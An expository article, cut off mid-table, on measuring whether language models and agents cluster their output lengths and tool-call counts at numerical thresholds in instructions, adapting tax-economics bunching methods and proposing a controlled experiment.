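# Do language model agents bunch at numerical thresholds in their instructions?

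## Numbers in instructions and what bunching at them would mean

Instructions to language models often contain numbers, as in "Write a report of at least 500 words." Suppose a model receives that request a hundred times, each time with a different subject. The reports might run from 520 to 1,400 words, with longer reports on more complicated subjects, or nearly all of them might fall between 500 and 540 words. Both sets would pass a check for compliance, but only the second suggests bunching, which means more outputs at or next to a threshold than there would be without it.

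The term "bunching" comes from tax research. Economists look for taxpayers whose reported incomes pile up at a kink, where the marginal tax rate changes, or at a notch, where the total bill jumps. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) recounts that in 2010 Saez related the surplus of taxpayers at a kink, called the excess mass, to the responsiveness of reported income.

Which pile a model produces matters to users in practice. Someone who asks for at least 500 words usually wants to avoid a thin answer and expects the subject to determine the length beyond that. In the packed pile, the subject no longer determines the length, and the answers probably lose content. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and checked each response against a fixed list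 of arguments for and against. Every model covered a larger share of the list as the permitted length rose from 50 to 1,000 words, although none passed 58.4 percent. The study varied maximums, so the result does not directly concern minimums. Still, a report that stops at 510 words when its subject would have taken 900 is likely to leave something out. With a maximum, the risk is unnecessary work. If "at most 10 searches" leads to ten searches on every question, the user pays for ten even when two would have been enough.

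### Floors, caps, targets and ranges

A floor is a stated minimum, such as "at least 500 words". A cap is a stated maximum, such as "at most 10 searches". An exact target is a single value, and a range has both a floor and a cap, as in "three to five examples". *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on floors, caps and exact targets by attaching "at least", "at most" and "equal to" to lengths between 16 and 8,192 words, across 360 tasks in English and Chinese.

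Judging whether an output meets an exact target usually requires a tolerance. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) allows a margin of ten for targets in words or tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and no margin for targets in sentences. Clustering at an exact target is just a result of following the instruction, so bunching is a question for floors, caps and ranges, where the instruction permits many values but outputs may still gather at one of them.

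Instructions to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, may set numbers for words, list items, cited sources, tool calls, tokens used, or the percentage of a program's code that its tests must run. Bunching is easier to identify when an instruction allows many values. "Three to five examples" allows only three, and a model might always give three examples for many reasons. A minimum of 500 words allows hundreds of lengths, so a cluster of responses at 510 words would be hard to attribute to chance.

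### Binding and slack thresholds

The meaning of bunching at a threshold depends on the model's natural length, which is how much it produces on a task when the instruction contains no number. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured this by deleting only the sentence "Write no more than N words" from the prompt. Average natural length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. The idea also applies to searches, sources and tool calls.

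A threshold is binding if the model's output would break it if the instruction didn't include the number, and slack if the output would satisfy it anyway. A cap of 300 words is binding for Kimi K3's average answer to these questions and slack for Grok 4's. Averages are only a rough guide, because the classification strictly applies to a single output on a single task. A model with a natural length of 181 words will sometimes write 230, and a cap of 200 is binding for those answers but slack for any that would have been under 200 anyway.

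The task also matters, because a length threshold can move an output freely only where the length is flexible. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues separate tasks with flexible length, such as answering an open question or writing a story, from tasks with a fixed output length, such as attaching a label to a review, and tasks whose output length follows the input length, such as translation. A translator who must turn a 300-word letter into at least 500 words has to add something that was not in the letter.

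Meeting one numerical requirement can also make another redundant. *ChatGPT doesn't respect word count* (Taylor, 2023) reproduces a blog-writing prompt from the website Content Bot that asks for over 1,000 words, at least nine sections, at least two paragraphs in each section and a closing description of at most 100 words. The section and paragraph minimums require at least 18 paragraphs. At 80 words each, these total 1,440 words, so the 1,000-word minimum has no effect.

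Suppose a model would write about 800 words on some task if given no threshold. The table shows how four thresholds would affect the length of its answers if it merely complied with them, and if it aimed for the number itself.

| Threshold | Mere compliance | Number treated as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Binding floor: at least 1,200 words | Answers rise to 1,200 or beyond | Answers gather just above 1,200 |
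| Slack floor: at least 500 words | No change | Answers shrink towards 500 |
| Binding cap: at most 500 words | Answers fall to 500 or below | Answers gather just below 500 |
| Slack cap: at most 1,200 words | No change | Answers grow towards 1,200 |

The binding rows are hard to interpret because clustering at a binding floor may only reflect compliance. If the floor is 1,200 words, a model that would otherwise write 800 and makes the smallest change needed to obey will write just over 1,200. A model that aims for 1,200 produces the same cluster.

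Slack thresholds distinguish the two explanations, because answers would meet them anyway and compliance alone would not change their length. If "at least 500 words" shortens 800-word answers to 520, the model is treating the floor as a target. If "at most 1,200 words" lengthens them to 1,150, it is treating the cap as one. The same reasoning applies to some answers when the threshold is binding. If a floor of 1,200 words shortens answers that would have run longer without it, compliance cannot be the cause.

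This behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who mentions 500 words rarely wants 5,000, and the number may be the best clue in the prompt to how long an answer they want.

A slack threshold can also change how much a model writes without causing bunching, so the two effects need separate names and tests. In the experiment by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, a cap of 1,000 words was well above every model's natural length, yet it lengthened every model's answers by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. The averages were still below the cap, between 280 and 881 words. Under a cap of 200 words, Grok 4's answers became shorter, falling from 181 words to 107.

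### How models and agents arrive at a countable output

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the text. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can yield answers of different lengths, so we can ask how a threshold changes the shape of the distribution of outputs.

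This procedure does not set the length in advance or count words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to append a word count to what they had written and found the counts unreliable. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models among them, which write out working before they answer, could already draft a short text, count it and revise. Software can also do the counting. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* describes a tool that a model can call while writing to learn how many tokens it has used. If a model can only estimate its length, answers aimed at a 500-word minimum would bunch loosely around 500, and some would fall short. Tool calls are few and easy to count, so bunching at a threshold for them could be much tighter.

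Training shapes when a model stops. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then on examples of instructions with good answers. After that, they score answers the model produces and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores, called rewards, may reflect the preferences of human raters or the judgement of another model. They may also be verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the output, for instance by counting its words. A checker for "at least 500 words" has the threshold built into it, so verifiable rewards are directly relevant to bunching.

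An agent is a model that acts in a loop with tools. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents answer questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. On each turn, the model writes an action, which can be a search, a lookup of the next sentence containing a keyword, or a final answer. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model sees on its next turn. The relevant output here is the number of actions the agent takes before it answers.

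### Stated limits and enforced limits

A model can exceed a limit stated in its prompt, but not one enforced by software. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes a research agent with enforced limits of 60 submissions to a prediction program and 600 calls to the language model. If the agent runs out of calls before naming its best result, the work stops, and the software allows up to two more calls only to name that result. The software does not count invalid submissions toward the 60, and it counts a submission only once if it succeeds after internal retries.

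The distinction matters because an enforced limit can cause bunching even when the model doesn't know the limit. In the basic version of the experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, the harness allowed eight actions, but the prompt did not mention the limit. When the search tool returned nothing useful, most of the agents kept searching until they ran out of actions. A chart of actions per question would show bunching at eight, but this would not be evidence of how the models respond to numbers, because they had not seen the limit. In another version, the prompt stated the budget and showed a running counter. The smaller models then gave most of their answers on the last permitted action, so their own decisions caused the bunching at eight.

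Any search for bunching in the length of generated text first has to rule out truncation by the software. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked models to critique photographs in 50 to 150 words and separately set the software to stop each critique at 200 tokens, or roughly 175 to 190 words. The critiques of one small model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, averaged 150.1 words, almost exactly the top of the requested range. This average is misleading as evidence of bunching, because about half the critiques were over 150 words and 92.1 percent ended without closing punctuation, a sign that the software had cut them short.

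### Direct and indirect evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used tax economists' methods to measure bunching in language model outputs. The closest work on both subjects is *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a theoretical paper on taxing people who delegate economic choices to AI agents. It notes that incomes may bunch at a kink or notch when an agent makes the choices, and examines what a government could infer about the taxpayer's welfare from this bunching. It does not measure how models respond to numbers in a prompt.

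What exists instead is evidence from experiments with other purposes, and some of it cannot speak to the question at all. Benchmarks of compliance are the clearest case. For a floor, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compute the deviation as

deviation = (output length − floor) / floor

and award 100 points whenever the deviation is zero or more, and 100 × e^(5 × deviation) points when it is negative. With a floor of 500 words, an answer of 450 words has a deviation of −0.1 and earns about 61 points. An answer of 501 words earns 100, and so does one of 1,400. The scoring is sensible for a test of obedience, but it erases exactly the difference between the spread pile and the packed one.

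Experiments that run the same task with and without a number are more useful, since they show how long the answers are when no number is given. Many report only averages, which can show that a threshold changed the length of the answers but not whether the lengths bunched near it. Ghiasvand and colleagues plot the distribution of critique lengths for seven models, both with word ranges and without any. When the range was 50 to 150 words, the models' averages were towards its upper end. Without a range, the models wrote well over 150 words, so shortening their critiques to comply with the upper limit could account for much of why the averages were so close to it.

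The agent experiments have the same problem. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues doubled the stated budget, the smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, which is strong evidence that the number determined when they stopped. But with a failing search tool and no stated budget, those models had searched until the harness stopped them. The budget was therefore a binding cap, and compliance alone would make their answers bunch there.

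## How tax researchers estimate excess mass

To tell whether a cluster of outputs is bunching, a researcher needs to know how many would have fallen near the threshold without it. Tax economists can't observe the same year's incomes both with and without a threshold. Instead, they estimate the distribution of incomes that would have occurred without it, called the counterfactual distribution, using incomes far enough away that the threshold probably didn't affect them. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that anonymous counts of tax returns at each income level are enough for this, and that researchers have also applied the method to retirement incentives, mobile phone services and test scores.

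### The kink model

The basic model comes from Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* People weigh their income after tax against the effort of earning it, and they differ in ability. In the usual version, a person chooses income z to maximise

z − T(z) − [n / (1 + 1/e)] × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

where T(z) is the tax bill, n is ability, and the last term is the cost of effort. If every dollar bears the same tax rate t, the best choice is

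z = n(1 − t)^e

The exponent e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. When 1 − t, the share of each extra dollar that people keep, rises by 1 percent, income rises by about e percent. If e is zero, tax doesn't affect how much people earn.

Now suppose there is a kink at a threshold K, with a tax rate of t₀ on income up to K and a higher rate, t₁, on income above it. People who would have earned less than K if t₀ had applied to all income earn the same as before. People who would have earned far more than K earn a little less, because they keep less of each extra dollar, but they stay above K. People who would have earned slightly more than K bunch at it. At t₁, the income above K is no longer worth the effort to them, so they cut back. They stop at K because income below it is still taxed at t₀, and at that rate they want to earn more.

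The marginal buncher is the person who cuts back furthest to reach K, from an income of K + Δz. This person would choose K + Δz at the old rate and exactly K at the new one. Ability is the same in both cases, so dividing one choice by the other gives

(K + Δz) / K = ((1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁))^e

and, when Δz is small compared with K,

Δz / K ≈ e × ln((1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁))

Nobody can observe Δz directly, but it determines how many people bunch. Everyone whose income would have been between K and K + Δz now reports K. Let h be the counterfactual density at K, which is the number of taxpayers per dollar of income. If h is roughly constant over this short interval, the number of bunchers is B ≈ h × Δz. Dividing B by h gives b, the excess mass relative to the height of the counterfactual distribution, and b is an estimate of Δz. The elasticity is then

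e ≈ b / (K × ln((1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁)))

Suppose the marginal tax rate rises from 20 to 30 percent at an income of 50,000 dollars. Without the kink, there would be 100 taxpayers in every 1,000 dollars of income, or 0.1 per dollar. With it, 200 extra taxpayers appear at the threshold. Then b = 200 / 0.1 = 2,000, so the marginal buncher reduced their income by 2,000 dollars. Since ln(0.8 / 0.7) is about 0.1335, the elasticity is 2,000 / (50,000 × 0.1335), or about 0.30.

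A kink produces a pile but no gap beside it, because people who would have earned just over 52,000 dollars also cut back and fill the space the bunchers left.

### Fitting the counterfactual distribution

Real piles are messier than this, because few people can control their income to the dollar. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues developed the standard way to measure these piles in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (2011). They used Danish tax records from 1994 to 2001, with 6.8 million yearly observations of wage earners within 50,000 kroner of the threshold for the top tax bracket. At that threshold, the share of each extra krone that workers kept fell by about 30 percent.

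They began by subtracting the threshold from each person's income and sorting the results into bins 1,000 kroner wide. They then set aside the 15 bins closest to the threshold and fitted a smooth curve to the others, using the regression

count(Z) = β₀ + β₁Z + β₂Z² + … + β₇Z⁷ + γ(Z) + error

where Z is a bin's distance from the threshold in thousands of kroner. The term γ(Z) takes a separate value for each of the 15 excluded bins and is zero everywhere else. It lets the regression match those bins exactly, so they have no influence on the curve. Without the γ terms, the curve runs smoothly through the excluded window and gives a counterfactual count for each bin there. The excess is the sum of the differences between the observed and counterfactual counts.

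This initial figure is too high. The extra people at the threshold came from higher incomes, so the counts to the right of the window are lower than they would have been without the kink, which lowers the counterfactual curve. Chetty and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up the counts on the right until the area under the counterfactual curve matched the number of people in the data. Because the correction and the excess depend on each other, they repeated the calculation until the answer stopped changing. They then divided the excess by the average height of the counterfactual curve in the window to get b.

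They used a bootstrap to calculate the standard error of b. They drew errors at random from the regression, used them to generate an artificial set of counts, and estimated b again. They repeated this many times and took the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. Because their data covered the whole population, the standard error measures how badly the polynomial fits rather than sampling error.

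The researcher still has to choose the width of the window and the degree of the polynomial. In Denmark, these choices made little difference at the top threshold. At a smaller kink at a lower income, the estimated excess shrank to zero as the degree increased. This is a good reason to distrust a small excess that appears under only one specification.

### Findings at kinks

Saez looked for bunching throughout the US income tax schedule and found little. Taxpayers bunched where tax liability begins and at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers that grows with earnings up to that point. At the credit's kink, only the self-employed bunched. Self-employed people report their own earnings, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. They may therefore have changed the earnings they reported rather than how much they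 worked. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Saez (1999) allowed for taxpayers' imperfect control over their income and found that the elasticity was small except among low earners.

In Denmark, b at the top threshold was 0.81, with a standard error of 0.05. Since the bins were 1,000 kroner wide, the marginal buncher gave up about 810 kroner a year, or roughly 135 dollars. The implied elasticity is about 0.01. Some groups bunched much more than others. The estimate of b was 3.54 for teachers, 1.79 for married women and 0.25 for single men, while soldiers didn't bunch at all.

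The smaller Danish kink, where the share that workers kept fell by about 10 percent, produced almost no bunching. Its b was 0.06, although the elasticity from the top threshold predicted 0.16. Differences in personal preferences are unlikely to explain why people bunched less there, because Chetty and colleagues found the same contrast when they followed individuals whose incomes moved from one threshold to the other. These people had a b of 0.54 when they were near the top threshold and 0.06 two years later, when they were near the smaller kink.

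Chetty and colleagues favour the explanation that changing one's income takes effort. An employee may have to find a job with different hours, and a small tax saving isn't worth the search. Economists call such obstacles optimisation frictions, which also include inattention and misunderstanding of the rules. Self-employed Danes, who face fewer frictions, bunched sharply at both small and large kinks. If frictions are this important, an elasticity of 0.01 greatly understates how people would respond without them. Chetty and colleagues think the elasticity without frictions is probably about ten times larger.

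They also found that wages bunched at the standard threshold even among workers with large deductions, who reach the top bracket at a higher wage and so had no reason to bunch there. Employers and unions had apparently designed jobs to suit the majority. Bunching therefore doesn't prove that each person in the bunch was responding to the threshold.

### Notches and optimisation frictions

A small pile at a kink could mean that people don't care much about tax, or that they care but can't easily adjust their income. Kleven and Waseem (2013) showed in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* that notches can help separate these explanations. Rewards used to train a language model can also contain kinks or notches.

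Suppose that the tax rate on a person's entire income is 20 percent up to 50,000 dollars and 22 percent above it. Someone who earns 50,000 keeps 40,000. One more dollar of income adds about 1,000 dollars to the tax bill, and take-home pay doesn't return to 40,000 until income reaches 51,282. Earning anything between these figures means working more for less money. Kleven and Waseem call this the dominated region. Its width is

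Δt × K / (1 − t − Δt)

where t is the rate below the threshold and Δt is the jump.

Bunchers also come from well beyond the dominated region. The marginal buncher is someone who is equally happy at K and at the best available income above it. Setting these two levels of satisfaction equal, and writing x for Δz / K, gives

1/(1 + x) − [1/(1 + 1/e)] × [1/(1 + x)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] × [1 − Δt/(1 − t)]^(1 + e) = 0

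Researchers estimate x from the size of the pile, then solve for e by computer. With an elasticity of 0.30, the two-point notch in this example draws in people who would otherwise have earned up to 57,400 dollars. With the same elasticity, the kink in the earlier example raised the marginal rate by ten points but drew in only people who would otherwise have earned up to 52,000 dollars.

Unlike a kink, a notch should leave a gap. In this example, nobody should earn between 50,000 and about 56,900 dollars. The shortfall of people above the notch is the missing mass, and it should equal the excess at the threshold unless some people leave the tax system. Analysts often choose the excluded window by extending it upwards until the two are equal.

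The dominated region is useful because no one should be in it, whatever their preferences. Even a person with an elasticity of zero would be better off earning 50,000 dollars. Anyone who remains there must face some friction or be unaware of the notch. If the counterfactual distribution puts 128 people in the region and 64 are still there, half of the people with a reason to move haven't done so. Dividing the observed excess by the share who did move, which is also one half, gives an estimate of the excess without frictions. In this case, it is twice the observed excess.

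Kleven and Waseem applied this method to Pakistan, where the income tax had 13 notches for the self-employed and 20 for wage earners. Their earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), covers about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Taxpayers bunched sharply below the notches, but about 90 percent of the wage earners who should have left the dominated regions stayed in them, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Without frictions, bunching would have been about ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed. People who had filed before were less likely to remain in a dominated region, which suggests that misunderstanding was a major reason people stayed.

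This correction for frictions is probably too small. People above the dominated region gain less by moving than people inside it, so a smaller obstacle can keep them where they are, and a larger share of them probably fail to move. The corrected figure is therefore a lower bound on the response. For an upper bound, Kleven and Waseem used the income at which the observed and counterfactual distributions meet again, which reflects the most responsive taxpayers. For the self-employed, most lower bounds on the elasticity were between 0.05 and 0.20, and most upper bounds were between 0.10 and 0.30.

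These elasticities are modest, yet without frictions, self-employed taxpayers at most notches would have changed their earnings by 5 to 15 percent. The notches created an incentive strong enough to give even fairly unresponsive people a reason to move. A strong incentive can therefore produce a large pile even when the underlying preference is weak, so the pile's size alone is a poor guide to the strength of that preference.

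### The identification problem

All of these estimates depend on a counterfactual distribution that nobody has observed. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) proved that researchers cannot learn anything about the size of the elasticity from the amount of bunching unless they restrict how people may differ from one another.

The kink example shows why. There were 200 extra taxpayers at 50,000 dollars, and we assumed that, without the kink, there would have been 100 in each 1,000 dollars of income just above that point. If there would have been 400 instead, the 200 people came from an interval only 500 dollars wide, and the elasticity is about 0.07. If there would have been 50, they came from an interval 4,000 dollars wide, and the elasticity is about 0.60. Researchers cannot tell from the data which number is right, because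 the kink moved all of these people to a single point, and their incomes no longer show how they would have been spread out.

A polynomial doesn't solve this problem, because it fills the excluded window with a curve that is smooth only by assumption. The data used to fit the curve are also mismatched, since people to the left of a kink face the old tax rate and people to the right face the new one. In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff describes the polynomial method as often internally inconsistent, but repairable.

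The criticism applies to the size of the response. Goff accepts that a spike at the threshold is still good evidence that some people responded to it, if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. But the spike is not enough to show how far those people moved.

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, show that researchers can determine the elasticity exactly from a notch, because the width of the gap above it depends on the elasticity and not on how many people would have been there without the notch. This doesn't contradict Blomquist and colleagues, whose result concerns the amount of bunching. However, the method requires an empty gap. Kleven and Waseem saw no clear gaps in the incomes of self-employed Pakistanis, because so many people had stayed just above the notches. In data like these, an estimate of the elasticity also depends on assumptions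 about frictions.

### Bounds, covariates and reference distributions

One response to the problem is to report a range of possible elasticities. Bertanha and colleagues assume a limit on how steeply the counterfactual density can rise or fall. This limit determines the highest and lowest possible densities just above the kink, and therefore the narrowest and widest intervals the bunchers could have come from. They applied this method to the Earned Income Tax Credit, where Saez had assumed that the density followed a straight line across the interval. For self-employed married people, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77, while their bounds start at 0.48. Under a standard formula, lowering the elasticity from 0.77 to 0.48 raises the best top tax rate from 37 to 48 percent.

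Bertanha and colleagues also used covariates, which are recorded characteristics of each taxpayer. If these characteristics predict most of the variation in income, researchers have to assume less about what the bunchers' incomes would otherwise have been. This approach gave an elasticity of 0.55 for the same group. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods agreed fairly well, so the assumptions mattered less.

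Goff restricts the shape of the distribution instead. The simplest restriction is that the density falls as income rises, which is plausible for a threshold in the upper part of the income range. The density above the threshold is then no higher than at the threshold, so the bunchers must have come from an interval at least as wide as b. This restriction gives no upper bound on the width. To get bounds on both sides, Goff assumes that the logarithms of the shares of people below and above each income are both concave. This limits how quickly the density can change, though Goff also has to limit how much people's income rankings would differ between the two tax rates. The bounds are wider when a pile is spread over several bins.

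Such ranges can still be informative. *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets* studied self-employed Norwegians and found that the bounds were often tight even under weak assumptions.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a reference distribution, which is data from a similar population, or the same population at another time, with no threshold at that point. Denmark's top tax threshold moved every year, and between 1997 and 2001 the bunching moved with it rather than with inflation or average wages. When Pakistan replaced its notches for wage earners in 2008, bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, except for a small remnant at 500,000 rupees, where a separate exemption from filing a return still applied.

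Waseem (2013) describes an even clearer case, company taxes in Pakistan, in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*. Most of the firms studied owed 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was greater. The two bills are equal when profits are 1.43 percent of turnover, and firms bunched there, with an excess 4.44 times the normal height of a bin. In 2008 the government suspended the turnover tax, and the excess at that point fell to 0.02. In 2010 it set the turnover rate at 1 percent, double the original, which moved the kink to 2.86 percent, and a new excess formed there. Natural peaks in the counterfactual distribution are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to appear at each of these points in the same years that the tax put a kink there.

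Goff examined 27 published bunching studies and found that about two thirds included a reference distribution. The shape restriction appeared to hold in nearly all of these distributions, although formal tests found violations in a substantial minority. Most violations were small, and they occurred mainly when people were choosing something other than an amount of money. With a language model, a researcher can get a reference distribution simply by deleting the number from the prompt.

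### Round numbers as false positives

People like round numbers, and tax thresholds tend to be round. A cluster of incomes at 50,000 dollars may therefore have nothing to do with the tax that starts there. The same confusion can arise with language models because their instructions usually contain round numbers, such as 500 words rather than 487.

In the Pakistani returns, almost 60 percent of the self-employed reported an income that was a multiple of 1,000 rupees, compared with about 8 percent of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute the difference to poor records among the self-employed. An employee can copy a figure from a payslip, while a shopkeeper may have to estimate. Bunching was larger at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000. Some people also rounded their monthly income, which gave them a second reason to report certain annual figures. For example, 240,000 rupees a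 year is exactly 20,000 a month, whereas 230,000 a year is not a round monthly amount.

Ignoring taxpayers' habit of reporting round numbers can greatly exaggerate the estimated response to a threshold. In the kink example, 200 extra taxpayers reported 50,000 dollars. Suppose 150 extra taxpayers also reported each comparable round number where the tax rate doesn't change. The kink would then account for only about 50 of the 200, and the estimated elasticity would fall from 0.30 to about 0.07.

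Kleven and Waseem dealt with rounding in two ways. They analysed only the taxpayers whose reported income wasn't a multiple of 1,000, and still found large piles below the notches. They also analysed all taxpayers, adding terms to the regression for each degree of roundness in yearly or monthly terms. The counterfactual distribution then had spikes at round numbers, and only the excess above a spike counted as bunching. The adjusted curve closely matched the observed spikes at round numbers without a notch, such as a large one at 250,000 rupees. It was less reliable at low incomes, because nearly all of the roundest numbers in that range were notches, which left few similar numbers for comparison.

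Thresholds that aren't round avoid the difficulty. Firms are unlikely to settle on a profit of 1.43 percent of turnover out of habit, so the bunching there is hard to explain without the tax.

Another Pakistani rule shows how hard it can be to tell habit from intention. The government taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Many taxpayers reported a share of exactly 50 percent, so they owed the higher rates. Kleven and Waseem suggest that these taxpayers either didn't know how their income was divided and entered the same amount for both types, or were aiming for the lower rates and misread the rule. When they excluded everyone at exactly 50 percent, there was still clear bunching just below it.

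## How to measure bunching in model outputs

A researcher studying a language model can sample the counterfactual distribution by deleting the number from the prompt and running the same tasks again. The researcher therefore does not need to estimate it by fitting a polynomial across the region around the threshold, as tax economists must.

As in a clinical trial, the comparison has a treated arm, where the prompt contains "at least 500 words", and a control arm, where the prompt is the same without that instruction. Unlike a patient who gets either the drug or the placebo, a task can go through both arms many times, provided that each run starts with no record of the others. Both arms then contain exactly the same tasks, so any difference beyond chance comes from the change to the prompt.

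### The estimator

The researcher first chooses a window next to the threshold, such as 500 to 539 words for a floor of 500. For each task i,

dᵢ = share of treated answers in the window − share of control answers in the window

The excess mass is the average of dᵢ over all tasks. If every task has the same number of runs, it equals the treated arm's share in the window minus the control arm's share.

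The margin of error has to allow for repeated runs. Five answers to one question tend to be alike, so they carry less information than single answers to five questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers as independent. The same problem arises when many questions share a reading passage, and on one such test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The mistake may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small.

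A bootstrap over tasks solves this. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps every run of each chosen task in both arms, and recalculates the excess mass. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of answers in this way. Keeping the two arms of a task together also makes the estimate more precise, because differences between tasks that affect both arms equally cancel out.

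Extra tasks usually help more than extra runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by random variation in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions, and extra runs reduce only the first kind. In Miller's worked example, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but further answers can never remove more than two thirds of the original variance.

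Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, because a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour. In a study of bunching, it would also shrink the spread of lengths being measured.

The whole procedure needs to be checked with a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses one that compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Here, the researcher would run the control arm twice and treat one set of answers as if its prompt had contained the floor. If the procedure works, the estimated excess should be close to zero.

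### A worked example

Suppose 200 tasks, each run five times, give 1,000 answers per arm, and the floor is 500 words. The table shows invented results for the control arm and two possible results for the treated arm.

| Length in words | No number | Floor of 500, result A | Floor of 500, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 550 | 40 | 40 |
| 500 to 539 | 60 | 420 | 660 |
| 540 or more | 390 | 540 | 300 |

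In result A, the excess mass is 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36. If all the answers were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

and the 95 percent interval would run from 0.33 to 0.39. The true uncertainty depends on how much dᵢ varies from task to task. If its standard deviation were 0.4, the standard error would be 0.4 / √200, or about 0.028, and the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.42.

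An excess of 0.36 is a lot of bunching, but compliance with the floor could explain it. There are 510 fewer answers below the floor, 360 more in the window and 150 more above the window. The simplest explanation is that the model lengthened answers that would have been too short, and usually stopped soon after 500 words. These totals don't show that the floor made longer answers shorter.

In Result B, by contrast, the number of answers with at least 540 words falls from 390 to 300, so at least 90 answers must have moved down from above the window. They would have met the floor anyway, so compliance cannot explain why they became shorter. The drop of 0.09 in the share of answers this long is more than four times its standard error of 0.021, again assuming independent answers.

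This is the test for pull from the slack side. For a floor,

share pulled down ≥ control share above the window − treated share above the window

For a cap, the researcher looks below the window instead, because answers there already comply and have no need to grow.

The test misses floors that shorten answers without bringing them near the threshold. For example, if a floor cut answers from 1,400 words to 900, the share with at least 540 words would stay the same, but the share with more than 1,000 would fall. Researchers should therefore also compare the two arms at every length.

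### Net flows and natural length

Result A doesn't rule out a downward pull, because shares show only the net flow, the number of answers that enter a region minus the number that leave it. If 200 long answers shrank into the window while 350 short ones grew past it, the region above the window would still have gained 150 answers.

Evaluations of social programmes face the same difficulty. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, showed that even an ideal experiment generally reveals only a programme's average effect, not how the effects vary from person to person, because nobody can be both in the programme and out of it. Likewise, a model never writes the same answer both with and without the number in its instructions.

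The control and treated shares above the window, c and t, limit the share of answers that could have been pulled down. That share is at least c − t (or zero, if c − t is negative) and at most the smaller of c and 1 − t. In result A, the limits are 0 and 390 answers.

Grouping tasks can narrow the range. Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* that calculating such limits separately for groups with different characteristics and then combining them never widens the range. Natural length is the obvious characteristic to group by. Suppose 120 of the 200 tasks usually produce short answers and the other 80 usually produce long ones, and that result A divides as follows.

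| Length in words | Short tasks, no number | Short tasks, floor | Long tasks, no number | Long tasks, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 540 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| 500 to 539 | 40 | 265 | 20 | 155 |
| 540 or more | 20 | 300 | 370 | 240 |

On the long tasks, the number of answers above the window falls from 370 to 240, so the floor lowered at least 130 answers. This drop doesn't show in the combined totals because 280 more answers to the short tasks ended up above the window. Counting the two groups separately also reduces the upper limit, because at most 160 answers to the long tasks and 20 to the short ones can have come down. The total number lowered is therefore between 130 and 180.

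The researcher should sort the tasks using a separate set of runs without a number in the instructions. Otherwise, tasks whose control answers happened to be long would go into the long group, and their treated answers would look shorter by comparison even if the floor had no effect.

Getting a single figure requires a stronger assumption, such as that the floor never changes how the answers within each group rank by length. The number of answers pulled down would then be exactly 130. Clements and colleagues likewise had to assume a strong link between people's outcomes with and without a programme to get plausible results.

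Another option is to pair individual answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes how two models can sample tokens using the same random draws. A researcher who controls the sampling software could do the same for two prompts, but the pairing would probably become less meaningful as the two texts diverged.

### A proposed experiment

A full experiment on length could use 200 open questions whose answers naturally range from about 200 to 1,200 words. After a pilot to measure these natural lengths, the model would answer each question five times in each of 11 arms, giving 11,000 answers per model.

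| Addition to the prompt | Arms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
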